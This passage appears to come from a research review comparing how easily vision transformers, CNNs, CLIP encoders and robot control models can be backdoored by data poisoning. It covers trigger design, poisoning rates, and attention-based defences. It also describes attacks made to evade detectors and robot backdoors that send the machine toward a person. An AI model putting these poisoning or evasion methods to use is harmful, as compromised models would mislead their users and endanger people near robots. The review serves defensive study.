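| CaiT | Attention | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |
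| ViT-Base | Attention | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
| VGG16 | Convolution | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| ResNet18 | Convolution | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 41.3 |
| PatchConv | Convolution, with attention at the end | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| ResNet50 | Convolution | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| ResMLP | Fixed mixing of patches | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |

According to the abstract, ViT is the least robust architecture, although CaiT, another transformer, has a slightly higher average attack success rate (ASR). In the 2022 paper, CaiT's ASR with hidden triggers was even higher, at 83.9%.

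The two full transformers have the highest averages, which supports the first premise. But the CNNs also differ widely. With hidden triggers, VGG16 scores 20 points above ResNet50 and only six below ViT-Base. PatchConv, which uses attention, scores about the same as the ResNets. ResMLP has the lowest average, but WaNet worked better on it than on VGG16 or ResNet18.

### Patches, overlays and the patch grid

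Which architecture is easier to backdoor can depend on the type of trigger. In *You Are Catching My Attention*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared pre-trained DeiT and ResNet models on ImageNet. They poisoned 10% of the images and trained each model for one pass through the data. One kind of trigger was a white square, either aligned with DeiT's patch grid or shifted by half a patch in both directions. The other was a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image at 2% or 4% strength in training and 20% at test time.

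| ASR (%) | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel square, on the grid | 91.5 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| 32-pixel square, on the grid | 93.5 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| 16-pixel square, off the grid | 92.4 | 94.6 | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Cartoon at 2% | 94.8 | 94.7 | 21.2 | 21.6 |
| Cartoon at 4% | 99.2 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 94.8 |

The DeiT models have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the ResNets when a 16-pixel square trigger is aligned with the patch grid and fills exactly one patch. When the trigger is off the grid and covers a quarter of each of four patches, DeiT-tiny's ASR falls by five points, to below both ResNets, and DeiT-small's falls by two, to just below ResNet50. The trigger's position makes almost no difference to the ResNets, which have no patch grid.

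An attacker who edits images digitally can line up the trigger with the patch grid if they know how the system resizes its pictures, but someone who puts a sticker on a street sign can't control where it falls on the grid. A larger trigger helps, and a square at least 31 pixels wide covers a whole 16-pixel patch wherever it lands. If the models Subramanya and colleagues tested also had 16-pixel patches, their 30-pixel trigger would cover a whole patch at 88% of possible alignments. Their tests were then close to the best case for an attack on a ViT, if the attack depends on covering a whole patch.

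With the faint cartoon, the ASR was over 70 points higher on the ResNets than on the DeiT models. But the backdoor would also be easier to notice on the ResNets, because it lowered clean accuracy by 10 points on ResNet18 and seven on ResNet50, compared with less than one point on either DeiT. At 4% strength, the ResNets lost about three points of clean accuracy and still had the higher ASR.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are more sensitive than CNNs to triggers that fill a patch and more robust to blended ones. Their results support this conclusion better than the broader claim that ViTs are more vulnerable in general.

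### Is attention the cause?

Comparing a ViT with a ResNet can't settle the second premise, because the two models differ in much more than attention. Subramanya and colleagues (2024) therefore trained two versions of ViT-Small from scratch on ImageNet, one with attention and one with ResMLP's mixing layers in place of attention, and attacked both.

| | With attention | With mixing layers |
|---|---|---|
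| Clean accuracy before poisoning (%) | 78.2 | 72.7 |
| ASR, *BadNets* patch (%) | 69.0 | 54.4 |
| ASR, hidden trigger (%) | 56.2 | 37.4 |
| ASR, WaNet (%) | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| Average ASR (%) | 50.9 | 37.4 |

Without attention, the average ASR fell by 13.5 points, to slightly below that of the three CNNs. Clean accuracy fell too, and being a worse classifier might also make the model harder to backdoor. But ResNet18 is seven points less accurate than ResNet50 and has a slightly higher average ASR, so lower accuracy doesn't always come with a lower ASR. The drop in ASR without attention is the best evidence that attention contributes to the difference, although it comes from one pair of networks.

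The experiment also suggests that attention is more vulnerable because it computes new mixing weights for each image. A ResMLP layer combines information from every patch too, so a trigger can affect the whole image within one layer there as well. If this reach were the problem, replacing attention with ResMLP's layers should not have helped. But ResMLP uses the same mixing weights for every image, so a trigger can't raise its patch's weight, as it did from 0.5% to 43% in the earlier example. Subramanya and colleagues similarly suggest that attention makes it easier for a few patches to dominate the features.

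Attention isn't necessary for a high ASR, however. In *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024) tested Vim, which processes patches in sequence and carries a memory from one to the next instead of using attention. They fine-tuned pre-trained models on ImageNet with a *BadNets* patch on 2% of the images. The ASR was 99.2% for Vim and 95.5% for DeiT-tiny.

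Lee and colleagues also tested MambaOut, which is built much like Vim but without the memory mechanism. Its ASR was only 35.3%, and they conclude that the memory makes Vim vulnerable. But they trained Vim for three passes and MambaOut for ten. When they trained both from scratch on German traffic signs, MambaOut had the higher ASR, at 60.4% compared with 48.5% for Vim. A part that seems to cause vulnerability in one setting may not do so in another, so the attention experiment also needs to be repeated on other data.

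Results from image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, suggest the opposite. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attacked transformers trained on driving scenes. Swin-T, which restricts attention to small windows, was about as easy to backdoor as a modern CNN. ViT-B and DeiT-S, which apply attention to the whole image, were harder to backdoor reliably. Zhang and colleagues suggest that global attention can weaken the signal from a small trigger, whereas Yuan and colleagues use global attention to explain why small triggers work so well on ViTs.

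Both could be right in their own setting. A trigger that receives a large share of the attention affects how the model represents the rest of the image, but otherwise it is only one patch among 196. How much attention it receives depends on what the model has learned, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how easy the model is to backdoor.

### Pre-training

ViTs usually need pre-training on a large collection of images because they have to learn from data that neighbouring pixels are related, whereas the design of a CNN already assumes this. Comparing a pre-trained ViT with a CNN trained on fewer images therefore tests the effect of the training data as well as the architecture.

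Of the CNNs that Doan and colleagues tested, BiT is the most like the ViT, with the same pre-training data and similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. With the *BadNets* patch, the ViT's ASR is only 1.1 to 1.7 points higher than BiT's, but up to nine points higher than VGG11's. The pre-training data alone can't explain VGG11's lower ASR, because VGG11 had the same data. The small gap between the ViT and BiT shows that a strong pre-trained CNN can be almost as easy to backdoor as a ViT. The paper's tables give one figure per model and don't show the variation between training runs, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

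Lee and colleagues trained ResNet18 and DeiT-tiny from scratch and found that attacks succeeded much less often on DeiT-tiny, the transformer. They averaged each result over three runs. On CIFAR-10, the mean ASR over 11 attacks was 91.5% for ResNet18 and 62.3% for DeiT-tiny. On German traffic signs, the mean over ten attacks was 80.5% for ResNet18 and 63.4% for DeiT-tiny.

The difference came from only some of the attacks. The *BadNets* patch had an ASR above 99% on both models and both datasets, and the blended picture had at least 98%. But on CIFAR-10, WaNet's ASR was 94% on ResNet18 and 27% on DeiT-tiny. With pre-trained models, Doan and colleagues had found almost 100% for both kinds of model. The sine-wave trigger worked better on DeiT-tiny, so even without pre-training, the CNN wasn't always more vulnerable.

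When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models on ImageNet instead, the *BadNets* patch had an ASR of 75.9% on ResNet18 and 95.5% on DeiT-tiny. The blended picture had a higher ASR on ResNet18 (98.6%) than on DeiT-tiny (92.2%), so ViTs don't always have a higher ASR. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern. Because the dataset changed along with the pre-training, these tests can't separate their effects.

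### Frozen layers

The largest gaps in favour of the first premise come from tests that freeze every layer except the last. In these tests, the backdoor works only if the patch already changes the clean network's features enough for the last layer to detect it. The tests therefore measure how much a patch changes a clean network's final features, not how easily the network learns a trigger when all its layers can change.

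Subramanya and colleagues' own explanation in 2024 fits this reading. They suggest that transformers keep fine image details deep into the network, where a CNN may have discarded them.

Without frozen layers, the gap was smaller in some fine-tuning tests and larger in others. With a *BadNets* patch, ViT-Base's attack success rate (ASR) was 13.4 points above ResNet18's in the frozen test. When Doan and colleagues fine-tuned their models, the original ViT's ASR was only 1.3 to 2.1 points above ResNet18's, but in Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning tests on ImageNet, DeiT-tiny's was nearly 20 points above it. These results don't show how much the frozen layers contribute, because the datasets and poisoning rates also differed and an ASR near 100% leaves little room for a gap.

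*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) varied the number of trained layers within one kind of model, OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Developers often build other systems on top of CLIP. ASR was nearly 100% when the attacker trained more than the last six layers, and lower with fewer. The paper attributes the drop to having fewer weights available to hold the backdoor, and to late layers being unable to change the deeper features enough when only they are trained.

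Testing models with frozen layers is still realistic for developers who retrain only the last layer. The results suggest that these developers face a greater risk with ViT-Base or CaiT than with a ResNet if someone poisons the new training data with patches. The results are weaker evidence about the risk to developers who train the whole model.

### Model size and poisoning rate

ViT-Base has more than three times as many weights as ResNet50, so its higher ASR could partly reflect its size. ViT-Small is a better comparison because it is about as large as ResNet50. In Subramanya and colleagues' 2024 tests, ViT-Small's average ASR was 11 points higher than ResNet50's, while ViT-Base's was 18 points higher. ViT-Small's ASR was much higher than ResNet50's with both patch attacks but five points lower with WaNet. So size may explain some of the gap in the average, but it doesn't explain why patch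 attacks work better on the transformer.

Larger models aren't always easier to backdoor. When Lee and colleagues replaced the tiny version of Vim with one nearly four times as large, the ASR of the *BadNets* patch fell from 99.2% to 82.4%. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a 16-pixel square on the grid had almost the same ASR against DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small.

The poisoning rate can matter more than size. Yuan and colleagues put a white square on different shares of the training images for DeiT-tiny, and the ASR fell from 94% at a 2% poisoning rate to 0.02% at 1%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) also reports that a *BadNets* attack at 1% failed on the tiny and small ViTs, and raised the rate to 10% to get a working backdoor.

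Researchers who tested at only one poisoning rate could conclude that these models are immune at 1% or very vulnerable at 2%. The threshold probably also depends on the training. Yuan and colleagues trained for a single pass with small steps, which gives the model little chance to learn from rare examples. To compare architectures fairly, researchers would need to test each one at many poisoning rates and measure how much poisoning it takes to reach a given ASR. They would also need to match the models' size and pre-training, train the same layers in each, and vary the trigger's position.

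### Large pre-trained encoders

Recent work confirms that attackers can backdoor large vision transformers. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) reports attack success rates between 98.3% and 99.6% for *BadNets* and blended triggers on two sizes of CLIP's ViT encoder. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* reports a 100% success rate on four CLIP transformers, with the concept "airplane" as the trigger.

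These figures don't show that a convolutional encoder would have been safer, and they are too close to 100% to rank the transformers. A less suitable attack can have very different success rates on two encoders. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that the *BadEncoder* attack worked well on an encoder called EVA but had an average ASR of only 2.2% on CLIP. The paper suggests CLIP's smaller capacity as a possible reason.

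ViTs may also be harder to repair than CNNs, even where they are no easier to backdoor. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), citing results from BackdoorBench, reports that defences which work well on CNNs do much worse on ViTs. Most of those defences came from work on CNNs, so the problem may lie more in the defences than in the models. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reduced the ASR to about 1% or less on three sizes of ViT, with little loss of clean accuracy. The paper attributes this partly to the attacker having fine-tuned a clean pre-trained model on poisoned data, which meant the model's ordinary knowledge and the backdoor were separate from the start.

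## What attention reveals about a trigger

When a trigger takes a large share of a vision transformer's attention, anyone who runs the model can locate the trigger by reading the attention weights. One defence from 2022 uses these weights to find the trigger and cover it. Another defence removes or rearranges patches at random and counts how often the model's answer changes. Attackers at first designed triggers to attract as much attention as possible, but more recently they have designed them to keep the attention looking normal.

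### How an attribution map marks the trigger

An attribution map scores each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Most ViTs predict the class from the final features of a class token, an extra item that passes through the layers with the patches but contains no part of the image. The class token collects information from the patches by attention. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own weights.

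The attention weights in one layer show only which features from the layer below went into the mixture, and those features are already mixtures themselves. A method called rollout traces them back to the image by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths. Let cⱼ be the share of the class token's attention that goes to position j, and aⱼₖ the share of position j's attention that went to patch k one layer earlier. The influence of patch k over the two layers is

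Σⱼ cⱼaⱼₖ

Suppose patch k contains a trigger and receives 43% of the attention from every position, as in the example in the previous section. Then aⱼₖ is 0.43 for every j, and because the shares cⱼ add up to 1, the sum is also 0.43. The result is the same wherever the class token attends afterwards, because every position already contains information from the trigger. Real layers also carry each position's old features forward, which dilutes this effect.

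Rollout marks whatever the model attended to, regardless of the class. In their 2022 paper, Subramanya and colleagues used GradRollout, which draws a map for one class. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of that class's score, then averages the results over the heads. The gradient measures how much the score would change if the weight changed slightly. The researchers always mapped the class the model predicted. If a trigger makes a model label a coffee pot as a deerhound, little else in the picture supports "deerhound", so the map should mark the trigger.

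They tested this on the hidden-trigger models from the previous section. Every layer but the last was frozen, so the attention weights were the same as in the clean pre-trained model. The model therefore did not learn from the poisoned images to attend to the 30-pixel square. A conspicuous patch apparently attracts attention without such training, and the poisoned last layer connects the patch to the target class.

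### Covering the marked region

The blocking defence runs the image through the model, draws the map for the predicted class, puts a black square over the map's highest point and runs the model again. This doubles the time per image. To measure how well the black square overlaps the trigger, Subramanya and colleagues divided the area the two share by the total area they cover, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

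| Model | Overlap with trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 83.9 | 31.0 | 85.3 | 74.2 |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| VGG16 | 0.19 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| ResNet18 | 0.07 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 55.4 |
| ResNet50 | 0.04 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 |

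For two squares of equal size, an overlap of 0.47 means the black square hides about 64% of the trigger, while 0.04 means about 8%. But both overlaps are averages, and 0.47 could also come from a black square that covers the trigger in some cases and misses it completely in others.

Blocking greatly reduced the ASR on the three models with attention and had little or no effect on the CNNs. It also lowered the CNNs' clean accuracy by 10 to 13 points, probably because their maps mark the object, which the black square then hides. A good map does not guarantee a good defence. CaiT had the best overlap, but blocking lowered its clean accuracy by 11 points and left it with an ASR nearly twice that of ViT-Base.

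The results also depended on the classes. Across the ten pairs of classes, ViT-Base's ASR after blocking ranged from 6% to 30%.

Blocking often restored the correct label too. ViT-Base classified 21.4% of triggered images correctly before blocking and 66.0% after. With blocking on, it classified 73.2% of clean images from the same classes correctly. CaiT's accuracy on triggered images rose from 5.8% to 56.8%. When the researchers also blocked parts of the images during training, ViT-Base's accuracy on clean images from the attacked classes rose by three points, and the ASR after blocking fell to 12.6%.

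CNNs need a different kind of map, and the choice of mapping method could have affected the comparison. The researchers tried three methods on ResNet18, and the ASR after blocking was between 42.2% and 43.2% each time. They conclude that the architecture, not the method, prevents localisation. This is plausible for ResNets, but VGG16's overlap is closer to PatchConv's than to ResNet50's.

The defence assumes that the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. In the main tests, the black square was exactly as large as the trigger, which was 30 pixels wide. Subramanya and colleagues also tried squares from 10 to 70 pixels wide. The ASR was lowest at 30 pixels, but almost every other size was still better than no defence. The method could therefore still help a defender who knows the size only roughly, for example because a sticker on a road sign looks smaller in the image when the sign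 is further away.

A trigger that covers the whole image is harder to block because it isn't in one place. In 2024, Subramanya and colleagues tested the defence on ViT-Base with a Hello Kitty picture blended over the image, and the ASR fell only from 86% to 65.2%. If the black square was again 30 pixels wide, it covered less than 2% of the image and left most of the cartoon in place.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* reports that both defences from 2022 work well only for patch triggers, and looks for a trace that other triggers share. It averages the difference between a model's internal features for the same images with and without the trigger, which gives a single direction. Removing this direction from the weights of 33 backdoored ViTs lowered their average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and their clean accuracy by less than a point. The attacks included spread triggers such as warps,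 so these triggers leave a trace inside the model even when they don't show up in the attention map. But finding the direction requires having the trigger, and the paper does not present this as a defence.

Covering part of a picture also destroys whatever was behind the trigger. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) presents a defence for robots that looks for patches with abnormal attention and reconstructs the image without them, so the robot still gets a complete picture.

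### Dropping and shuffling patches

Doan and colleagues don't look for the trigger. They disturb the image many times and watch how the model's answer responds:

1. Take fewer than 1,000 clean images and record the model's label for each.
2. Cut each image into a grid. In each trial, drop some randomly chosen patches and record whether the label changes. Do the same with a copy in which the patches are in random order.
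3. Count the label changes for each image, separately for dropping and shuffling.
4. Set the dropping threshold at the 90th percentile of the clean counts and the shuffling threshold at the 10th percentile.
5. Put each new image through the same trials. Flag it if dropping changes its label more often than the first threshold or shuffling changes it less often than the second.

Dropping parts of an image exposes local triggers because the target label depends on one small area. Suppose the grid has 64 squares, each trial drops six, and the trigger lies within one square. The trigger then disappears in about 9% of trials. Over 50 trials, it should disappear between four and five times on average, with a 99% chance of disappearing at least once. Each time, the model is likely to return to the real label. The label of a clean picture doesn't depend on one small area in this way. On CIFAR-10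 and German traffic signs, the ViT lost little accuracy even when nearly half the image was missing.

A reflection or warp trigger covers so much of the picture that dropping a few patches leaves most of the trigger in place. Shuffling the patches works better here because it breaks up the object but leaves a piece of the trigger in almost every patch. When a clean picture of a lorry is shuffled, its predicted label changes often. With a trigger reflection added, the model tends to keep predicting the target label. STRIP, described earlier, also treats an unusually stable prediction as suspicious.

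The table gives results for the original ViT. The first two columns of figures are for a *BadNets* patch, and the last two are for Refool's reflections.

| Dataset | Patch: triggered images caught (%) | Patch: clean images flagged (%) | Reflection: triggered images caught (%) | Reflection: clean images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 0.5 | 90.0 | 16.8 |
| German traffic signs | 94.9 | 1.2 | 84.1 | 4.4 |
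| Tiny ImageNet | 95.8 | 35.3 | 90.9 | 12.3 |

According to the paper's text, the method wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images on ViTs. With a patch trigger, this is true of the original ViT on the two easier datasets, but on Tiny ImageNet the method flagged more than a third of clean images, and the rate was just as high for DeiT.

The 35% rate is surprising given the thresholds. At most 10% of the calibration images lie above the 90th percentile and at most 10% below the 10th, so the two tests together should flag no more than about 20% of new clean images if these resemble the calibration images. The higher rate suggests that the images differed or that the experiment used other settings. Tiny ImageNet is also harder for this method, since the ViT's clean accuracy fell more there when patches were missing.

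The detector was less useful on CNNs. On ResNet18 with the patch trigger, it wrongly flagged 11% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 10% on German traffic signs and 44% on Tiny ImageNet. CNNs lose accuracy quickly when image patches are removed, so their predictions for clean images also change often.

Doan and colleagues also used the method to clean a poisoned training set without any trusted images. They trained a model for 50 passes, removed the flagged images, and trained a new model on the rest. The dropping test flagged an image after a single label change. For the patch trigger, the ViT's ASR fell to 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% on the other two datasets, close to chance. Clean accuracy fell by about 1% on Tiny ImageNet and hardly changed on the others.

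### Attacks built around attention

The triggers in these tests were ordinary squares, cartoons and reflections. Other attacks use a trigger designed for the transformer. DBIA (Lv et al., 2021) is for an attacker who has a trained ViT but not its training data. The attacker takes substitute images, adjusts a patch to maximize the model's attention to it, and fine-tunes the model on images with the patch. *MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian et al., 2024) re-ran DBIA on four datasets and reported an ASR between 96% and 100%, although the patch was easy to see.

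BadViT, by Yuan and colleagues, uses a similar patch but plants the backdoor by poisoning data with false labels. The attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and has some of its training data, but cannot change the training procedure. The attacker optimises one patch to attract attention in every layer across many images. On six transformers, the ASR was 100% after one pass through the poisoned data. The same patches had an ASR of at most 0.02% on clean models, so they did not work as ordinary adversarial patches.

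Optimising the patch to attract attention greatly reduced the number of poisoned images needed. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the optimised patch had an ASR of 95% on DeiT-tiny, while a white square of the same size had no effect. A version only four pixels wide reached an ASR of 99.9% with 10% of the data poisoned. A very faint patch also worked, with an ASR of 98% when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255.

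A TrojViT attacker chooses influential patches, optimises a trigger for them, and alters a small number of bits in the model's stored weights, so the attack needs no poisoned training set. In Gong and colleagues' tests, its attack success rate was between 96% and 98%. Their re-runs may understate the success of some attacks, however. They got at most 20% for WaNet in the same tests, whereas Doan and colleagues had got nearly 100% on ViTs.

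SWARM, a 2024 attack by Yang and co-authors, targets prompts, which are extra tokens that enter a ViT along with the image patches. A developer can adapt a frozen ViT to a new task by training a few of these tokens. SWARM's attacker trains them together with a trigger and one more token that works as a switch. When the switch token is present, the trigger produces the target class. Without it, the model is meant to classify even triggered images normally, so a user who tests the model in that state would see no backdoor behaviour, and blocking or shuffling patches would not reveal any.

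Megatron's attacker has the least access. They supply correctly labelled images and don't know the victim's architecture or training method. They optimise a trigger on their own ViT so that the model's last attention layer treats a triggered image like one from the target class, and so that the area around the trigger has more influence on the prediction. They then make poisoned images much as in the hidden-trigger attack, but with faint pieces of the trigger instead of the whole pattern.

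When the trigger had to move images from one class to another, Megatron's ASR was about 96% on all four datasets. A random trigger used in the same procedure reached only 52% on CIFAR-10, so optimising the trigger made a large difference. The attack also worked on transformers other than the default DeiT, with an ASR between 79% and 92%.

Megatron needs a lot of poisoned data. Gong and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, and report an ASR on CIFAR-10 of 78% at a rate of 2% and 94% at 10%. At 10%, there are as many poisoned images as there are images in the whole target class. Someone who supplies a few images to a large dataset could not poison that many.

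### How the defences fare against these attacks

Gong and colleagues claim that Megatron withstands both blocking and patch processing, even though an optimised patch attracts the attention that the attribution map measures, which might make it easy to find. Megatron's trigger consists of several small, faint pieces, any one of which can activate the backdoor.

Yuan and colleagues' account of how well the dropping test detects BadViT is inconsistent. They applied the test to 500 clean and 500 triggered ImageNet images, with four drop rates and three numbers of trials. At the setting that caught the most triggered images, it caught 99.6% of them. The paper also gives 99.6% for clean images, under the heading "TNR", which normally means the share correctly left alone and would make the detector almost perfect. But Yuan and colleagues interpret the number as the share of clean images wrongly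 flagged, which would make the detector useless.

Their interpretation fits the other results better. In each of the 12 settings, the figures for clean and triggered images are within five points of each other, while across settings they range from about 12% to nearly 100%. A detector that cannot distinguish clean from triggered images would produce this pattern. If the column gave the percentage of correct decisions, the same detector would be almost perfect at one setting and much worse than guessing at another.

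Later tests were more favourable. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the dropping and shuffling method with its own new detector. Its BadViT test used Caltech-101, which has about a tenth as many classes as ImageNet, so clean predictions may have been more stable. BadCLIP is an optimised patch for CLIP, and BadVision is a faint overlay that makes a captioning model describe images wrongly.

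| Attack | Dropping and shuffling: caught (%) | Dropping and shuffling: clean flagged (%) | DetectViT: caught (%) | DetectViT: clean flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 90.6 | 18.4 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| TrojViT | 87.6 | 21.4 | 90.8 | 5.9 |
| BadCLIP | 87.0 | 26.8 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| BadVision | – | – | 96.0 | 3.0 |

The older method caught most of the triggers but also flagged about a fifth or more of the clean images. Even though one image in 20 had a trigger in these tests, far more than most systems would encounter, only about one in five of its BadViT alarms would be correct. It has no result for BadVision because it counts label changes, and the model in that test produces captions instead of labels.

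### Comparing the attention heads

DetectViT compares the class token's attention across heads. In a clean image, the heads usually attend to different places, and their attention is about equally concentrated. Huang and colleagues found that a conspicuous patch draws nearly all the heads to the same spot, while a faint overlay affects some heads much more than others.

The detector therefore computes two scores in every layer and keeps the highest value of each. The first is the average similarity between the heads' attention patterns, which is high when they all attend to the same patch. The second is the variance across heads of the entropy of each head's attention. With 196 patches and base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 7.6 for a head that spreads its attention evenly and 0 for one that puts it all on a single patch.

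Both scores are necessary. The similarity score alone detected none of the BadVision images, while the entropy score detected 96%. The method runs the model only once and took about 0.01 seconds per image in the BadViT test, compared with 0.67 seconds for dropping and shuffling.

To set the thresholds, the defender computes both scores for 128 clean images, which need not resemble the model's usual inputs. An image is suspicious if either score is more than three standard deviations above the average for those clean images. If the scores followed a normal distribution, each threshold would wrongly flag less than 0.15% of clean images. The actual rate reached 5.9% with the default calibration set and 20% with 64 pictures of food, so the choice of calibration images matters more than a normal distribution would imply.

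An alarm also does not prove that the model has a backdoor. TrojViT changes only the final classification layer, so the attention weights match a clean model's, yet DetectViT still detected 91% of TrojViT's triggered images. The optimised patch attracts attention whether or not the model has learned to respond to it, so an adversarial patch on a clean model could raise the same alarm.

Huang and colleagues trained some attacks to keep both scores normal and conclude that this cannot be done without ruining the attack. BadCLIP's ASR fell from nearly 100% to 15%, and BadViT kept its ASR but lost half its clean accuracy. But when BadVision's training suppressed only the entropy score, the detector caught none of the triggered images, and the attack, though much weaker, still had an ASR of 35%.

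Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) designed the attack in *PASTA* to keep attention looking normal, so it would be a stronger test. They found that a ViT trained with a trigger in one patch often responds to it in neighbouring patches too, while a CNN is more sensitive to its position. They compared a small CNN on CIFAR-10 with a large pre-trained ViT on ImageNet, so other differences between the models may have contributed. PASTA trains the model with a faint trigger in several places and keeps the attention maps close to those of clean images. The average ASR was 99.1% wherever the trigger appeared.

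The paper also reports that, against three defences designed for ViTs, PASTA is 2.79 times as robust as earlier attacks. PASTA was not among the nine attacks Huang and colleagues tested, so it is unclear whether comparing the heads would expose it. Their method also needs a class token, which some transformers lack, and they acknowledge that it cannot detect triggers that are natural features of the scene.

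## How attacks on robots and embodied agents compare with the image baseline

An embodied agent is a model that controls a real or simulated robot by repeatedly receiving information about its surroundings and choosing an action. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that work in simulated homes. At each step, the agent gets the current camera image, the user's instruction and a text record of its earlier actions, then chooses its next action, such as picking up an object.

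A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. For the robot arm in *AttackVLA* by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), each action is a list of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Some VLAs divide each number's range into 256 steps and predict the numbers one by one, as a language model predicts words. Others produce a stretch of smooth movement at once.

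Attackers of robots, like attackers of image classifiers, want the model to behave normally until the trigger appears. They usually poison training examples and measure an attack success rate (ASR). For a robot, each training example is a demonstration, a recording of images and the actions that went with them, so the attacker falsifies actions instead of class labels. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, has 50 demonstrations per task, so poisoning 10% of a task's demonstrations means altering five recordings.

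A classifier gives one answer and is finished, whereas an agent has to keep going. Zhan and colleagues write t̂ for the first step at which the trigger is visible:

behaviour at step t = the user's task if t < t̂, and the attacker's task if t ≥ t̂

The agent should therefore continue the attack even after the trigger has left its view. It also sees the trigger from many distances and angles as it moves. The attack is judged by whether the agent reaches the attacker's goal rather than by its answer to one picture.

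### From one frame to a whole task

If a trigger works on 97% of single images and a robot must respond correctly to 20 images in a row to complete the attacker's task, the chance of completing it is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, assuming each response is independent. The same model therefore has an ASR of 97% per image and 54% per task. Successful attacks in *BEAT* took nine steps on average, so under the same assumption, a task rate of 80% would require a success rate of about 97.6% per step.

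Real errors are not independent but clustered, because a chair that hides a knife in one frame probably hides it in the next. If all the failed frames fell in the same 3% of runs, the other 97% would succeed. If no run had more than one failed frame, 60% of runs would contain one and only 40% would succeed. A success rate of 97% per frame is therefore compatible with any task success rate from 40% to 97%, and a robot that can recover from a wrong step may do better.

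Some attacks need the backdoor to activate only once. In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) attacked the planning model of a simulated four-legged robot, using rough ground under its feet as the trigger. The backdoor was meant to make the planner send the robot towards a cylinder representing a person, and it did so on 61 of 80 triggered samples (76%). Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot crossing the rough patch produces several samples, so the chance of at least one activation could be higher. With three independent samples, it would be 99%.

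False alarms add up in the same way. The planner wrongly chose the cylinder on one of 80 clean samples. At that rate, a robot making 20 independent decisions per run would head for the person at least once in 22% of clean runs, so an error rate that seems negligible for a classifier can make a robot's backdoor easy to notice.

### What counts as a successful attack

Li and colleagues compared several attacks on three VLAs in LIBERO and used a different definition of success for each kind of attack. The table gives ASRs averaged over the three models for attacks with a trigger in the image.

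| Attack | Trigger | What counts as success | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Patch of pixels | The robot fails the user's task | 99.4 |
| BadVLA | Red mug | The robot fails the user's task | 98.3 |
| TabVLA | Red dot | The robot stays in a fixed state, with the gripper open | 88.3 |
| BackdoorVLA | Popcorn container | The robot carries out a movement the attacker chose | 46.2 |

Li and colleagues propose the BackdoorVLA attack. Its low score doesn't make it the weakest, because it has to make the robot perform the attacker's chosen movement, which might mean reaching for another object, gripping it and carrying it somewhere else. An attack that only has to stop the robot from putting a cup on a plate can succeed in countless ways. Of the four rows, only the last resembles the usual image attack with one target class. BadVLA is more like the attack in *BadNets* that aimed for any wrong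 label.

When any failure counts as a successful attack, a robot that often fails without an attack will have a high ASR. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They report an ASR of 100% for BadVLA against the SpatialVLA model on LIBERO-10, the hardest of the four groups of tasks. But the SpatialVLA versions with Li and colleagues' own backdoor completed only 14% to 23% of those tasks without any trigger. If the BadVLA version was similar, most of its failures were not caused by the attack.

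*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which also counts failed tasks, is a clearer case. On LIBERO's long tasks, two clean models, ACT and DP, failed 47.7% and 50.2% of the time. With the backdoor and the trigger, they failed 45.7% and 43.2%. The paper lists these figures as attack success rates, although both models failed less often under attack than when clean.

### Does BadNets-style poisoning work on robots?

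None of the main tests in these papers includes a baseline called *BadNets*, but several include a similar one that uses poisoned demonstrations and otherwise ordinary training.

*BEAT* has the most direct comparison. In one simulator, the trigger was a kitchen knife, which the agent was meant to pick up and put on the sofa. In the other, it was a vase, which the agent was meant to drop on the floor. Zhan and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on a mixture of normal runs and attack runs, which is the plain poisoning baseline. They then added contrastive trigger learning, which used pairs of images of the same moment in the same scene, one with the trigger and one without. This stage raised the model's preference for the attacker's action on the image with the trigger and for the normal action on the image without it.

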